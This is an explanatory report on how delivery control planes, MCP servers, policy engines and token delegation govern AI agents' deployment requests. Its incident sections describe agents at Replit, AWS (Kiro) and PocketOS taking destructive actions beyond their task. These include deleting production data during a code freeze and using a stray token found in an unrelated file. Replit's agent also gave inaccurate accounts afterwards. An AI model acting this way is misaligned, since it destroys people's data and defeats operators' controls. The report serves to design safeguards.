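# How delivery platforms check, carry out and record deployment requests from AI agents

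## What is deployment tooling, and what does a delivery control plane do?

Deployment puts a change to software or infrastructure into service. Deployment tooling is the software that does this work. It includes pipelines that run scripts, controllers that keep servers in the state set out in a written description, and command-line clients that change a running system immediately. Both engineers and AI agents now operate these tools. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and calls tools to complete a task, such as releasing software to production. An organisation can give the agent credentials to use the deployment tools directly, or it can place a central service, called a delivery control plane, between the agent and the tools. The control plane approves or rejects each deployment request, carries out the ones it approves and keeps a record.

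### From a code change to a running service

In an online payments service, for example, an engineer finishes a change and pushes it to Git, the version-control system in which most teams keep their source code. A continuous integration (CI) system, such as GitHub Actions or Jenkins, then builds the program and runs its tests. If they pass, the CI system publishes an artefact, a packaged copy of the program that other machines can run without rebuilding it. The artefact has a readable tag, such as 2.4.1, and a digest, which is a cryptographic hash of its exact content. The digest is the more reliable identifier because someone can later move the tag to a package with different content, which would have a different digest.

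The artefact next passes through environments, which are separate copies of the running system. Staging is for testing releases, and production serves real customers. Promotion moves an artefact from one environment to the next. *Continuous Promotion with Kargo*, a guide by Akuity, the company behind the promotion tool Kargo, distinguishes promotion from deployment in the narrow sense. Deployment makes the running state match a desired state. Promotion determines whether and when to write a new desired state for the next environment. According to Akuity, a CI system cannot make that decision because it tracks builds and has no model of what is currently running in staging.

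Many teams also keep the desired state in Git, a method called GitOps. A controller such as Argo CD compares the files in Git with the running system and changes the system until the two match. The running system is usually Kubernetes, which runs packaged programs across a group of machines called a cluster. If a team uses Kargo for promotions, Kargo polls the place where CI publishes artefacts, finds a new version and notes its digest. Once the version is eligible for an environment, through an automatic policy or a person's approval, Kargo creates a record of the promotion, edits the version reference in that environment's Git directory and pushes the commit. Argo CD picks up the commit and updates the cluster. If the environment then passes its health checks, Kargo marks the version as verified, and it can move to the next environment.

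Rollback returns an environment to an earlier version after a bad release. Teams that use scripts tend to revert a Git commit, which is awkward when the release changed several files or repositories. Kargo instead promotes the last verified version again, using its digest to identify it. Akuity sells a managed edition of Kargo, so it has a commercial interest in arguing against scripts, but it concedes that scripts are still the right choice for one application with two environments and no compliance requirements.

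Terraform and kubectl also matter for agents. Terraform creates and changes infrastructure, such as networks and databases, from text files. The command-line client kubectl lets anyone with the right credentials change a Kubernetes cluster without going through Git or the pipeline. Version 2.4.1 can therefore reach production through a Kargo promotion, a manual commit, a pipeline run or a kubectl command, so a rule that covers only one of these routes can be bypassed through another.

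### How an agent calls a tool

The following sections use the example of Maya, an invented engineer who works on the payments service. Production runs version 2.4.0, and 2.4.1 has passed its checks in staging. Maya asks her agent to promote 2.4.1 from staging to production.

The language model inside the agent only produces text, so it cannot act on a cluster directly. The program around it acts on text that follows an agreed format. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises this exchange. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*. MCP has three parts: the host, which is the application Maya types into; the client, which is a connector inside the host; and the server, which is a program that offers tools.

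Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a chapter of the current specification, sets out the sequence. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server returns its tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its parameters. The model picks a tool and fills in the arguments, and the client sends the choice as a `tools/call` request. The server does the work and returns a result, which the client passes back to the model. For Maya's request the call might look like this, with an invented tool name and the routine fields left out:

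```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "promote_release",
    "arguments": {
      "service": "payments",
      "version": "2.4.1",
      "from": "staging",
      "to": "production"
    }
  }
}
```

How an MCP server handles a call depends on who built it. Harness, a delivery vendor, publishes one with 11 general tools (such as list, get and create) that work with 142 types of resource. For each call, the server looks up the resource type in a registry, builds the matching web request and sends it to Harness's API. Because this server translates calls for an existing API, any permissions and rules that apply to the agent's request have to come from the platform behind it or from something in between.

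If the arguments are wrong or an underlying system refuses the request, the server can return an error in the tool result. The specification recommends that clients show these errors to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. This works well for a badly formatted date but less well for a refused deployment, because a model that treats the refusal as another obstacle may try a variation of the request.

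### What MCP leaves open

MCP provides a common interface. AI Engineer's *Model Context Protocol* explains that this reduces the need for a separate connector between every application and every service, while leaving permission and execution decisions to the systems responsible for them. The call above specifies a service, a version and a destination, but it does not establish whether Maya may release to production or whether 2.4.1 is fit to go there.

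Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes support for authorization optional. When a server on the network supports it, the client attaches an access token to every request. The token carries scopes, which are labels for broad permissions such as reading or writing files. If the token lacks the necessary scopes, the server should refuse the request and name the ones it needs. A server may determine the necessary scopes from the request's arguments, so that it requires more for production than for staging, but someone has to write that logic. A server that runs locally and communicates with the client through standard input and output should instead take its credentials from its environment, which in practice can mean whatever keys the developer has put there.

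The security principles of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) cover user consent, data privacy and caution with tools, but its maintainers acknowledge on the official site that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The specification requires servers to implement proper access controls but lets implementers decide what those controls are. It also recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, without prescribing how. Access can be broad by default. *Agent to MCP server* documents that, in Solo's product for registering agents, any deployed agent can invoke every tool on an MCP server until an administrator writes a policy that narrows the set.

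The revision of 28 July 2026 made outside control easier. Previously, every request depended on a session set up earlier between client and server. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, complained that platform teams had no clean way to authorise one specific call, from one agent on behalf of one user, without reconstructing the session's context. Requests no longer depend on a session, and for servers on the network the method and tool name also travel in HTTP headers. According to the release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a gateway can authorise on those headers directly. A server can also have selected arguments copied into headers. If the server's developers marked the destination in Maya's call that way, an intermediary could tell a production request from a staging request without opening the message body, though it would still need a rule to apply.

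### The delivery control plane

The term "control plane" comes from system architecture. Snowflake's *The Agentic Control Plane* gives the usual account, in which the control plane governs how work is configured and the data plane does the work. The same split applies to releases. A delivery control plane receives deployment requests, permits or rejects each one, starts the permitted work on the deployment tooling and records what happened.

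A delivery control plane need not replace the tools underneath it. CloudBees, for instance, presents its product Unify as one control plane above a customer's existing Jenkins and GitHub Actions pipelines, which keep running as before while a named approver decides what ships. Akuity, by contrast, runs the delivery pipeline itself. In both designs, the service that decides on a request also takes part in the release, which distinguishes it from two related categories with similar names.

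IBM's *What is an agent control plane?* defines a related system, the agent control plane in the general sense, as one that deploys, operates, monitors and governs AI agents across an organisation. It deploys the agents themselves, and it covers customer-support and procurement agents as well as Maya's, so it may not include staging or releases.

The other neighbouring system is the agent gateway, which stands between agents and the many systems they call, checks each call and forwards the ones it allows. Docker's *MCP access policies* describes a gateway where administrators choose which MCP servers developers may register and can require approval for particular tool calls. A gateway can also log its decisions, but when it allows Maya's call, it only forwards the call and returns the reply. Another system has to edit the Git directory, watch the rollout and determine whether 2.4.1 is healthy.

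In launch material carried by Help Net Security's *Akuity gives AI agents operational context to safely ship software*, Akuity claims that "generic AI gateways" lack the deployment history, cluster health and change lineage that its own platform captures. This is a vendor's description of its competitors, and it somewhat overstates the gap. *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec*, a guide from the authorization vendor Permit.io, has the gateway gather extra context before a policy check, and that context could include the release history. The remaining difference is that a delivery control plane carries out the release. An organisation can use both, with a gateway for all agent traffic and a delivery control plane behind it for releases.

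These products are recent. In October 2025 the delivery vendor Octopus Deploy announced a locally installed server for exploring deployments and diagnosing failed ones, in *Octopus MCP Server Now Available, Enabling Powerful, Secure AI Workflows* (2025). Other delivery vendors followed, and during 2026 their emphasis moved to governed access. In April Platform Engineering's online event *Meet Unify* (2026) presented the CloudBees product as "governed AI". In July GitLab argued in *How to govern agentic AI, MCPs, and AI code assistants* (2026) that permissions become the control point once agents can modify pipeline configuration and push changes without a person reviewing each step. Riley (2026), in *Akuity gives AI agents a governed path into production*, reported the launch of Akuity's two products on 14 September: an MCP server that connects the agent, and an Agentic Control Plane that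 authenticates each request and applies policy to it.

The difference between the two years is not sharp, since Octopus Deploy already advertised its 2025 server as secure and auditable by default. Adoption of these products also does not show that agents are releasing much software through them. Major League Baseball, the early user in Akuity's announcement, reported that the control plane found more than 100 degraded applications within hours, which is diagnosis rather than deployment. Snowflake's *The Enterprise Guide to MCP Gateways* (2026) cites a 22-fold rise in MCP tool calls at the monitoring company Datadog since the last quarter of 2025, but that figure does not separate calls that read data from calls that change a system.

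### Roles, policies and enforcement

A control plane needs rules for deciding on requests, and most products start with role-based access control (RBAC). Administrators give permissions to roles and then assign the roles to people or programs. The MCP server for CloudBees Unify works this way. According to CloudBees' documentation, every signed-in user sees every tool, but a user with only read permissions cannot trigger a workflow, and somebody outside a team cannot reach that team's components. The agent has the permissions of the user account that connected it, so an organisation that wants the agent to do less than Maya can do must connect it through an account with fewer roles.

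A role can specify that Maya may promote the payments service, but roles are poorly suited to conditions such as "only versions that passed staging" or "never during a change freeze". For these, organisations use policy as code. They keep the rules as versioned, testable text in a language such as Rego or Cedar, and a policy engine evaluates each request against them. Redpanda, whose Agentic Data Plane governs agents' access to tools and models, combines the two methods. It converts role assignments into permits and evaluates them together with the rules that administrators write. Admin is the only built-in role with any permissions on that product, so every finer grant has to come from a policy.

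A policy engine cannot block a request unless something enforces its decision. The *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes the policy engine, which decides whether to grant, deny or revoke access, from the policy enforcement point, which applies that decision when somebody requests the protected resource. In the Permit.io guide, the gateway is the enforcement point, a separate component evaluates the policy, and the MCP server handles only its own business logic. For Maya's request, the enforcement point could equally be the delivery control plane's interface, which would start the promotion only if the engine returned a permit.

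The separation lets one set of rules serve many enforcement points, but it can also fail in several ways. Redpanda warns that policy changes reach its enforcement points asynchronously, so a newly saved rule may not yet be in force. Redpanda's engine fails closed, meaning that it denies a request when it cannot complete the check, such as when a rule that forbids something produces an error. An engine that skipped the broken rule could allow the action it was meant to prevent. The rules also have no effect on routes without an enforcement point, such as a kubectl command run from a laptop that holds cluster credentials.

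### The path of Maya's request

If Maya's organisation sends agents' deployment requests through a delivery control plane, the promotion of version 2.4.1 passes through these stages:

1. The agent turns her sentence into a tool call.
2. The control plane establishes whose authority the call carries.
3. The policy engine evaluates the request.
4. An authorised person approves or rejects it, if the rules call for one.
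5. The deployment tooling carries out the promotion.
6. The control plane completes the record of the request, the decision and the result.

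## How does this differ from letting the agent call the tools directly?

Maya's agent could call the deployment tools directly from a shell, a text interface for running commands, on a computer that holds credentials for the production cluster. It could also call them through a thin MCP server, one that holds a single API token for a tool such as Argo CD and attaches it to every call it forwards. Both arrangements are quick to set up, and both include some checks.

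### Maya's request by each route

Suppose the agent has a shell on Maya's laptop, where kubectl has working credentials for production. The model writes a command, and the program around the model runs it:

```
kubectl set image deployment/payments \
  payments=registry.example.com/payments:2.4.1 \
  --namespace production
```

kubectl sends the change to the cluster's API server under Maya's account. The API server checks whether her roles allow her to edit the payments deployment and saves the new version, and the cluster starts replacing the running copies. No step checks whether 2.4.1 passed in staging or whether the company has declared a change freeze. The command also identifies the package by its tag, so the cluster runs whatever the tag points to at that moment.

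If the team uses GitOps, Argo CD may undo this release. The files in Git still list 2.4.0, so Argo CD finds that the cluster differs from Git. If the team has configured it to correct such differences automatically, it restores 2.4.0, perhaps minutes after the agent has told Maya that the release succeeded.

The agent could instead edit the version in Git and push the commit, and Argo CD would then roll out 2.4.1. That is still a direct tool call, but the service hosting the Git repository may add a check. If the team requires a second engineer to review changes to the production directory, and the agent's account cannot bypass the requirement, the release waits for that review even though the organisation has no control plane.

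With a thin MCP server, the agent never handles a cluster credential. It calls one tool to point the payments application at the new version and another to apply the change. The server adds its token and passes both calls to Argo CD, which checks the permissions of the account that the token belongs to. Argo CD checks Maya's permissions only if the token is hers.

With a delivery control plane, the agent sends the `promote_release` call from the previous section and should have no credentials that Argo CD or the cluster would accept. The control plane looks up the digest and staging results for 2.4.1, applies the organisation's rules, and uses its own credentials to carry out the promotion.

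| | Shell with credentials | Thin MCP server with one token | Delivery control plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the credential | The machine on which the agent runs commands | The MCP server | The control plane; the agent can only connect to it |
| Where the decision is made | In the permissions of the cluster or cloud | In the permissions of the tool behind the server | In the control plane's rules, and then in the tool's permissions |
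| What the agent can ask for | Any command the credential allows | The operations the server offers | Delivery operations, such as promoting a version |
| What runs | The command as the model wrote it | One API call with the model's arguments | A promotion that the platform team defined in advance |
| What the system records | The tool's log entry, under the credential's account | The tool's log entry, under the token's account | The request, the decision and the result, linked together |

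The control-plane column describes a complete design, and an actual product may not implement all of it. The two direct routes can also be stricter than shown here if the credential has narrow permissions.

### Checks that remain on a direct call

A thin MCP server often has settings that limit what an agent can do, but the permissions of the account it connects with set a firmer limit. For example, the database company Aerospike calls the profiles in its MCP server, such as the read-only one, a "convenience guardrail". Its documentation says that enforcement comes from the roles of the database user the server connects as.

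The same applies to deployments. The MCP server from Octopus Deploy starts in read-only mode. If an administrator turns that mode off, the agent can create releases and trigger deployments, and the company advises using an API key with only the permissions the work needs. Maya's organisation could issue a key that can deploy the payments service to staging and nowhere else. If the agent then tried to deploy to production, Octopus would reject the request. This control requires no additional service.

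Like other role-based permissions, these cannot restrict the agent to versions that passed staging. A team can enforce that condition in a pipeline, provided the agent has no credentials that let it bypass the pipeline.

Direct calls are also logged, but the entries may not distinguish Maya from her agent. If the agent uses her kubectl credentials, the cluster records the change under her name. If the agent had its own service account, the log would identify the agent but not the person who asked for the release.

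These examples also show that an organisation with an MCP server may be using either route. The CloudBees Unify server looks like a thin layer to the agent, but the delivery platform behind it can decide on releases and carry them out. According to CloudBees' *Secure your MCP connection*, the platform also logs all MCP activity under the user's account. An MCP server in front of a bare cluster has no such platform behind it, even if its tools have identical names.

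### One vendor's two products

Akuity documents both arrangements. It created the open-source Argo CD MCP Server and sells the Agentic Control Plane as part of its platform. Xu (2025) compares the two in *Argo CD MCP Server*, a company post that Akuity updated in October 2026.

The open-source server offers 16 tools. Eleven read information, such as an application's status, events or logs. The other five can create, update, delete or sync an application, or run an action on one of its resources. Syncing makes Argo CD apply the desired state from Git to the cluster. All 16 tools are available by default, and a read-only setting disables those five. The server has no setting that allows only some of the five, so a team that wants its agent to sync applications but never delete them has to set that restriction in the permissions of the Argo CD account the token belongs to.

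The server takes its token from an environment variable or an HTTP header, never from the arguments of a tool call. According to Xu, this keeps the token out of the model's context and the tool-call logs. The token is less protected from an agent that can also read files, because Xu's setup for the VS Code editor puts it in a configuration file, `.vscode/mcp.json`. An agent with a shell on the same machine could open that file and use the token without going through the server. If the team has put the read-only setting in the same file, an agent that can edit the file could also change the setting before the server next starts.

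The Agentic Control Plane covers Argo CD, Kargo and data from all of a customer's clusters, and is read-only by default. An agent can never do more through it than the user who connected the agent, and the platform records each action under that user and tags it as an MCP action. This resolves the ambiguity in the kubectl example, because an auditor can see that the action used Maya's authority and came through an agent's connection. Riley adds that a policy layer can block sensitive production actions that the user is otherwise allowed to perform. The organisation could therefore let Maya promote to production herself but forbid her agent to do so.

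Akuity's descriptions of identity differ slightly. Riley reports that the control plane authenticates each request as the person who connected the agent, while Xu's comparison lists "the user or API key". An API key may belong to a program, and the record alone would then not be enough to identify a person.

Akuity's claim, in launch material carried by Help Net Security, that open-source MCP servers give agents raw access with "no identity inheritance, no policy layer and no agent-aware audit trail" is too broad. PyPI's *MCP server for read-only access to Argo CD instances* describes an open-source server that reuses the person's existing browser login to Argo CD and so has that person's permissions. It is read-only, so it could not promote 2.4.1, but it passes the user's identity to Argo CD without a control plane. Akuity's criticism fits its own open-source server better, because that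 server has no rules beyond the read-only setting and Argo CD attributes its actions to whichever account the token belongs to.

The open-source server is free, and an organisation can run it on its own machines. In October 2026 the Agentic Control Plane was in early access and available only on Akuity's cloud, so a company that cannot let an outside service reach its production clusters could not use it. The differences in permissions and records come from Akuity's own account of its products, which describes how the control plane should behave but does not measure how often it prevents a bad release.

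### A test for any checking layer

Computer security has had a standard for judging such layers since the 1970s. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could safely share one computer. Defences at the time mostly kept outsiders away from the machine, but Anderson's panel was more concerned with a malicious user who had legitimate access and could write and run programs. An agent with a shell has similar powers. The comparison holds even if the agent isn't malicious, because a mistaken command can do the same damage as a hostile one.

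The report's answer was the reference monitor. Under this concept, every attempt by a program to reach another program, data or a device goes through a check against a list of authorised kinds of access. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that performs the check:

1. It must be tamper-proof, because anyone who can alter the mechanism can make its answers worthless.
2. It must always be invoked. If some programs can skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves meet the requirements for tamper-proofing and size.
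3. It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can establish that it works correctly in every case.

Anderson applied the requirements to a Honeywell computer and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, including when it worked on a user's behalf. The check was therefore not always invoked. The operating system itself could not count as the checking mechanism either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely.

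A delivery control plane can fail in the same ways. If the agent can still use Maya's kubectl credentials, her laptop becomes part of the security apparatus under Anderson's second requirement, as does every pipeline and stored token that can still change production. The control plane can't enforce anything until the organisation removes those credentials or makes them read-only.

Tampering is a particular problem with coding agents because they edit text files, and policy as code consists of text files. If the agent that requests a release can also change the release policy without review, the policy does not constrain it. The size requirement is harder to meet. A platform that tracks builds, stores deployment history and monitors cluster health is a large program, and probably none on the market would satisfy Anderson, who wanted a proof of security. A separate policy engine at least reduces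 the part that needs the closest scrutiny, since a team can test the policy rules without testing the rest of the platform.

The report's concept of a reference monitor assumes that the system has already identified the user correctly, which limits what a checking layer can achieve. Anderson also saw little chance of making a system secure by retrofit, a concern that applies to control planes that sit on top of tools with many existing ways in. A reference monitor only establishes that an access is authorised. If Maya's role allows her to delete the production environment, a perfect reference monitor will let her agent delete it, unless the list of authorised actions treats her agent differently.

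### Incidents in production

Agents have damaged live systems through access they already had. Three cases have enough public reporting to show how that access worked, although the companies involved dispute parts of one. In all three, the agent deleted something, and none involved releasing a new version, so a control plane that handled only promotions would not have received any of the requests. The cases help identify which check was missing, but they cannot establish how often direct access goes wrong, because nobody publishes a count of the changes that agents make without trouble. Experiments are a better source on how much checking helps.

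### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Replit sells a platform where an agent builds applications that people describe in ordinary language. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, tested it. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze" that Lemkin had declared.

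Fortune's report does not identify a particular credential, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, explained in his reply that an agent working in development could delete data from the production database. Nothing separated development from production, and nothing outside the agent appears to have enforced the code freeze. The Stack (2025) mentions complaints from users that the assistant ignored requests for a code freeze, which suggests that the freeze was an instruction to the model, with no platform setting to enforce it.

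The public record consists mainly of Lemkin's posts, including text that the agent generated afterwards. According to The Stack, he did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. The agent's text was also unreliable. The agent wrote that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data, and Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. In reply to a question, the agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but an explanation generated by a model does not establish why the model issued the command.

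The Stack questions whether "production" is the right word for a project Lemkin had built quickly to try out the product. This makes the loss less serious, but the technical fault is the same. Masad called the fault unacceptable and began to correct it by automatically separating development databases from production ones.

A delivery control plane would have prevented the deletion only if the agent had no other connection to the production database. In that case, the main protection would have been the lack of another connection. If the development and production databases are separate, an agent in development cannot reach production data, whether or not the organisation also has a service that evaluates requests.

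### Amazon Web Services and Kiro, December 2025

In February 2026, the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reported a 13-hour interruption to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) system that lets customers examine their cloud costs. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make certain changes. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

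Amazon disputes the account in a public reply. It attributes the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the event affected one service in one of its 39 geographic regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon calls the interruption brief but does not give its length.

The two accounts agree that the agent worked with an engineer's permissions and that those permissions were too broad. Employees told the Financial Times that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The employees also said the engineer did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, but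 it asks the person using the tool, who may be the engineer who wanted the change.

"User error" and "AI error" can therefore both be correct explanations, because the role permitted the deletion and the model selected it. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, but that doesn't show that an engineer would have chosen to. Amazon also says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more frequent with AI tools, but it gives no figures. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* argues that Amazon's new safeguards are hard to square with its explanation. This is not a strong objection, because companies also tighten access after ordinary human mistakes.

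The Financial Times also reported an earlier disruption involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon told the newspaper that this incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". This report does not rely on the case because there is too little public evidence about it.

Amazon's internal postmortem of the December event probably contains a fuller record, but outsiders cannot use it to settle the disagreement. A control plane could have prevented the deletion if it had been the only way to alter the environment and had required a second engineer to approve deletions, though that engineer might have approved this one. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for production access, which supplies the missing check and can be added to an existing access system.

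### PocketOS and Railway, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking, payment and vehicle-tracking software for car-rental businesses. It kept its production data with Railway, a cloud provider. That data was deleted on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane. He wrote it about a day after the deletion, while he was still trying to recover the data and was angry with both vendors involved.

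According to Crane, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway. It searched for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway's tokens at the time gave access to its whole API, including volume deletion. The agent deleted the production database in nine seconds with a single request. This also deleted the volume-level backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume.

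Most of the missing checks were on the platform's side. The token was not restricted by operation or environment, and the API did not require confirmation. PocketOS had also stored the token where the agent could read it, although Crane writes that the company did not know how powerful it was. The project had written rules, and in its later explanation the agent quoted one that forbade destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane concludes that instructions in a prompt are only advisory and that the API and the token system should enforce the rules. His reasoning matches Anderson's first two requirements, since a model can fail to follow a rule in its prompt and no separate mechanism applies that rule to the request.

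This case left more of a record than the other two. Crane reproduces the command, which shows the operation and the volume's shortened identifier. The request carried a valid token but nothing that identified the sender as an agent. In its written explanation, which Crane treats as a confession, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This is plausible, but it has the same weakness as the explanation in the Replit case.

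Railway confirmed, in a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), that a deletion through the API took effect at once, while the same action in the web dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that agents tend to work through the API and MCP, whereas the company had built many of its protections into the dashboard and other interfaces that people use. Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, by 27 April. By then Crane had restored a three-month-old backup and spent a day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

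Crane also criticises Railway for promoting an MCP server to users of coding agents the day before the deletion. The agent did not use that server but called the API with curl, a common command-line program for sending web requests, so even strict controls on the MCP server would not have applied to the request. A delivery control plane would have failed for the same reason if the token was still in a readable file and Railway still accepted it. A token restricted to managing web domains would have stopped the deletion whichever route the request took.

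Railway changed the API to delay all deletions by 48 hours, as the dashboard already did. The delay applies whether the request comes from an agent with a stray token or from a control plane that has approved the wrong request. Railway was still reassessing its token permissions when it announced the change, so a token as broad as the one in this case could therefore still start a deletion, but the customer would have two days to cancel it.

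## Whose authority does an agent's request carry?

A delivery control plane must establish whose permissions to check. Maya typed the request to promote version 2.4.1, her agent turned it into a tool call, and an MCP server may have attached a credential that belongs to neither of them. Some products treat the agent as Maya, some give it its own account, and some check both accounts. Maya is allowed to release the payments service to production, so her request can succeed under any of these arrangements. The choice of arrangement matters when Leo, an invented colleague who is allowed to release only to staging, asks for the same promotion.

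### The agent acts as the user

With CloudBees Unify, Maya connects her agent by signing in through her browser, as she would for the web interface. The sign-in uses OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application access to a service without sharing a password. CloudBees then applies Maya's permissions to the agent's requests. Harness's hosted MCP server works the same way, and so does Akuity's control plane when a person connects the agent.

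Maya's promotion succeeds and Leo's fails because only Maya has the roles required. Nobody has to set up permissions for the agent, and it can't gain access that its user lacks. But it does get access it doesn't need, as the agent in the December 2025 AWS incident did.

*RFC 8693*, an internet standard for exchanging access tokens, calls this arrangement impersonation. The service that receives the token cannot tell the agent from the user within the rights that the token covers.

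The same product can support more than one arrangement. If an organisation runs Harness's server on its own machines, the server uses a single API key, which can belong to a person or a service account. If the key is Maya's and her whole team uses the server, every member's agent acts as Maya. If an organisation connects the agent to Unify through a limited service account, as CloudBees advises, the platform no longer checks Maya's permissions.

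### The agent has its own account

Octopus Deploy recommends giving an agent a separate account from the start. In *End-to-end Kubernetes deployments with the Octopus Deploy MCP server*, Kapelonis "strongly" advises creating a new key and a service account for the agent, so that auditors can separate its actions from those people take in the web interface. Octopus Deploy's *Service accounts* describes an account type made for this purpose. An administrator creates the account, adds it to one or more teams to give it permissions, and issues a key. Octopus labels the account as an agent throughout the product, and auditors can filter the log for agent activity.

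Suppose Maya's organisation creates an account named `release-agent` that can deploy the payments service to staging and production but cannot delete anything. When Maya asks for the promotion, Octopus checks the permissions of `release-agent` and starts the deployment. The agent now has far fewer permissions than Maya. It can also work when nobody is signed in. According to the open-source project Envoy AI Gateway, an agent that starts at 3 am with no browser cannot use browser sign-in.

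However, Octopus does not check Maya's permissions. If Leo can use the same agent, his production release succeeds too, because the request arrives with a valid key for an account that is allowed to deploy to production.

### The confused deputy

Leo's release is an example of the confused deputy problem, in which a privileged program uses its privileges for someone who lacks them. Leo can get the release just by asking, without stealing a credential or intending any harm.

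Thin MCP servers with a shared key are particularly prone to this. In the personal blog post *Exploring ArgoCD's New MCP Server with Kagent*, matcham89 connects an agent to Argo CD through an account called `argocd-mcp` and gives that account the admin role. This is a trial setup, but on a shared system anyone who could send requests to the agent could use its admin permissions. Restricting who can connect to the server helps only partly. Xu explains that when an operator opens Akuity's open-source MCP server for Argo CD to other machines, it requires incoming requests to present a token unless the operator turns that check off. The token keeps strangers out, but if the server holds one Argo CD key, Argo CD applies the same permissions to requests from Maya and Leo.

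Alternatively, each user's session can carry that user's own credentials. MintMCP, a gateway vendor, offers customers both options for Octopus Deploy. With a shared key, every request runs under one service account, and Octopus attributes all activity to that account. With a key for each user, Octopus applies that user's permissions, so Leo's production release fails. The organisation then has more keys to issue, store and withdraw.

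The current MCP specification prohibits the MCP server from sending Argo CD the token it received from Maya's client. Model Context Protocol (2026) requires clients to state which server a token is for and servers to validate the tokens they receive. The API gateway vendor Zuplo explains that a server must accept only tokens valid for its own resources and must not pass a client's token to another service. Otherwise, a token that Maya granted for one server could work at every service that accepted it. In *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, Dissanayaka (2026) writes that the specification's July 2026 revision turned lessons from confused-deputy failures into requirements. To call Argo CD, the server therefore needs either its own key or a new token that represents Maya.

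### One token for two identities

RFC 8693 defines a way to obtain that new token, called token exchange. The new token can identify both the person and the agent, an arrangement the standard calls delegation. The person is the subject and the agent is the actor. For Maya's request, an exchange could work like this:

1. Maya signs in, and the program that runs her agent receives a token that identifies her.
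2. The program sends this token to the organisation's authorization server, together with a second token that identifies the agent. It also names the control plane as the service it wants to call.
3. The authorization server validates both tokens and checks whether this agent may act for Maya. Her token can include a `may_act` field that names a permitted actor.
4. The authorization server issues a new token, which the program attaches to the `promote_release` call.

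The new token might contain these fields, with invented values:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://delivery.example.com",
  "exp": 1791334800,
  "scope": "promote",
  "sub": "maya@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "release-agent"
  }
}
```

The `iss` field identifies the issuer, `aud` identifies the service that may accept the token, and `exp` gives its expiry time. The `sub` field identifies Maya as the subject, and `act` identifies the agent. If the program had sent only Maya's token in step 2, the result would have been impersonation, because the authorization server would have had no actor to record.

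Requests often pass through several services, and the standard represents this by nesting one `act` field inside another. If the control plane exchanges Maya's token for one that Argo CD accepts, the control plane becomes the current actor and the agent moves into the nested `act` field. According to Jones and colleagues, a service must ignore earlier actors when it decides on access. Argo CD therefore could not apply a rule about `release-agent`, so the control plane would have to enforce any such rule before the second exchange.

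The agent also needs a reliable way to prove its own identity in step 2. IBM Research has proposed using SPIRE, a system that verifies running programs, to establish which agent is calling, and Keycloak, an OAuth server, to manage the user's delegated identity.

Standards for representing whose authority an agent's request carries are still incomplete. RFC 8693 lets the authorization server decide whether to issue a token with two identities, and it does not require the receiving service to check the permissions of both. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft proposal from April, observes that existing specifications lack a consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token. Two products that support token exchange may therefore interpret the resulting token differently.

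### The platform checks both identities

GitLab has implemented a version of the two-identity approach on its own platform. GitLab (2025) introduced it as composite identity, arguing that AI agents had made simple questions, such as who wrote a piece of code, hard to answer. Under the current rules in GitLab's *Composite identity*, each flow (GitLab's term for an automated workflow) runs with a token that belongs to a service account and also contains the ID of the user who started the flow. GitLab permits a request only if both the user and the service account have access to the resource, and it applies the more restrictive of their two roles.

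The service account has the Developer role. Suppose Maya has the more powerful Maintainer role, and her organisation lets only Maintainers push changes to the production directory in Git. If she asks a flow to change the version there from 2.4.0 to 2.4.1, GitLab rejects the push, even though she could push the change herself. The flow can instead open a merge request, a proposed change that a Maintainer can review and accept. A flow that Leo starts can't access a project that he can't access, even if the service account is a member of it.

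GitLab's chat agent does not use composite identity. Scheduled automations run without a user, so only the service account's role limits them, and an organisation therefore has to control who can edit them. A flow can reach any project open to both the user and the service account, including projects where the user has never run it. If the user owns a whole group of projects, only the service account's memberships effectively limit which projects the flow can reach.

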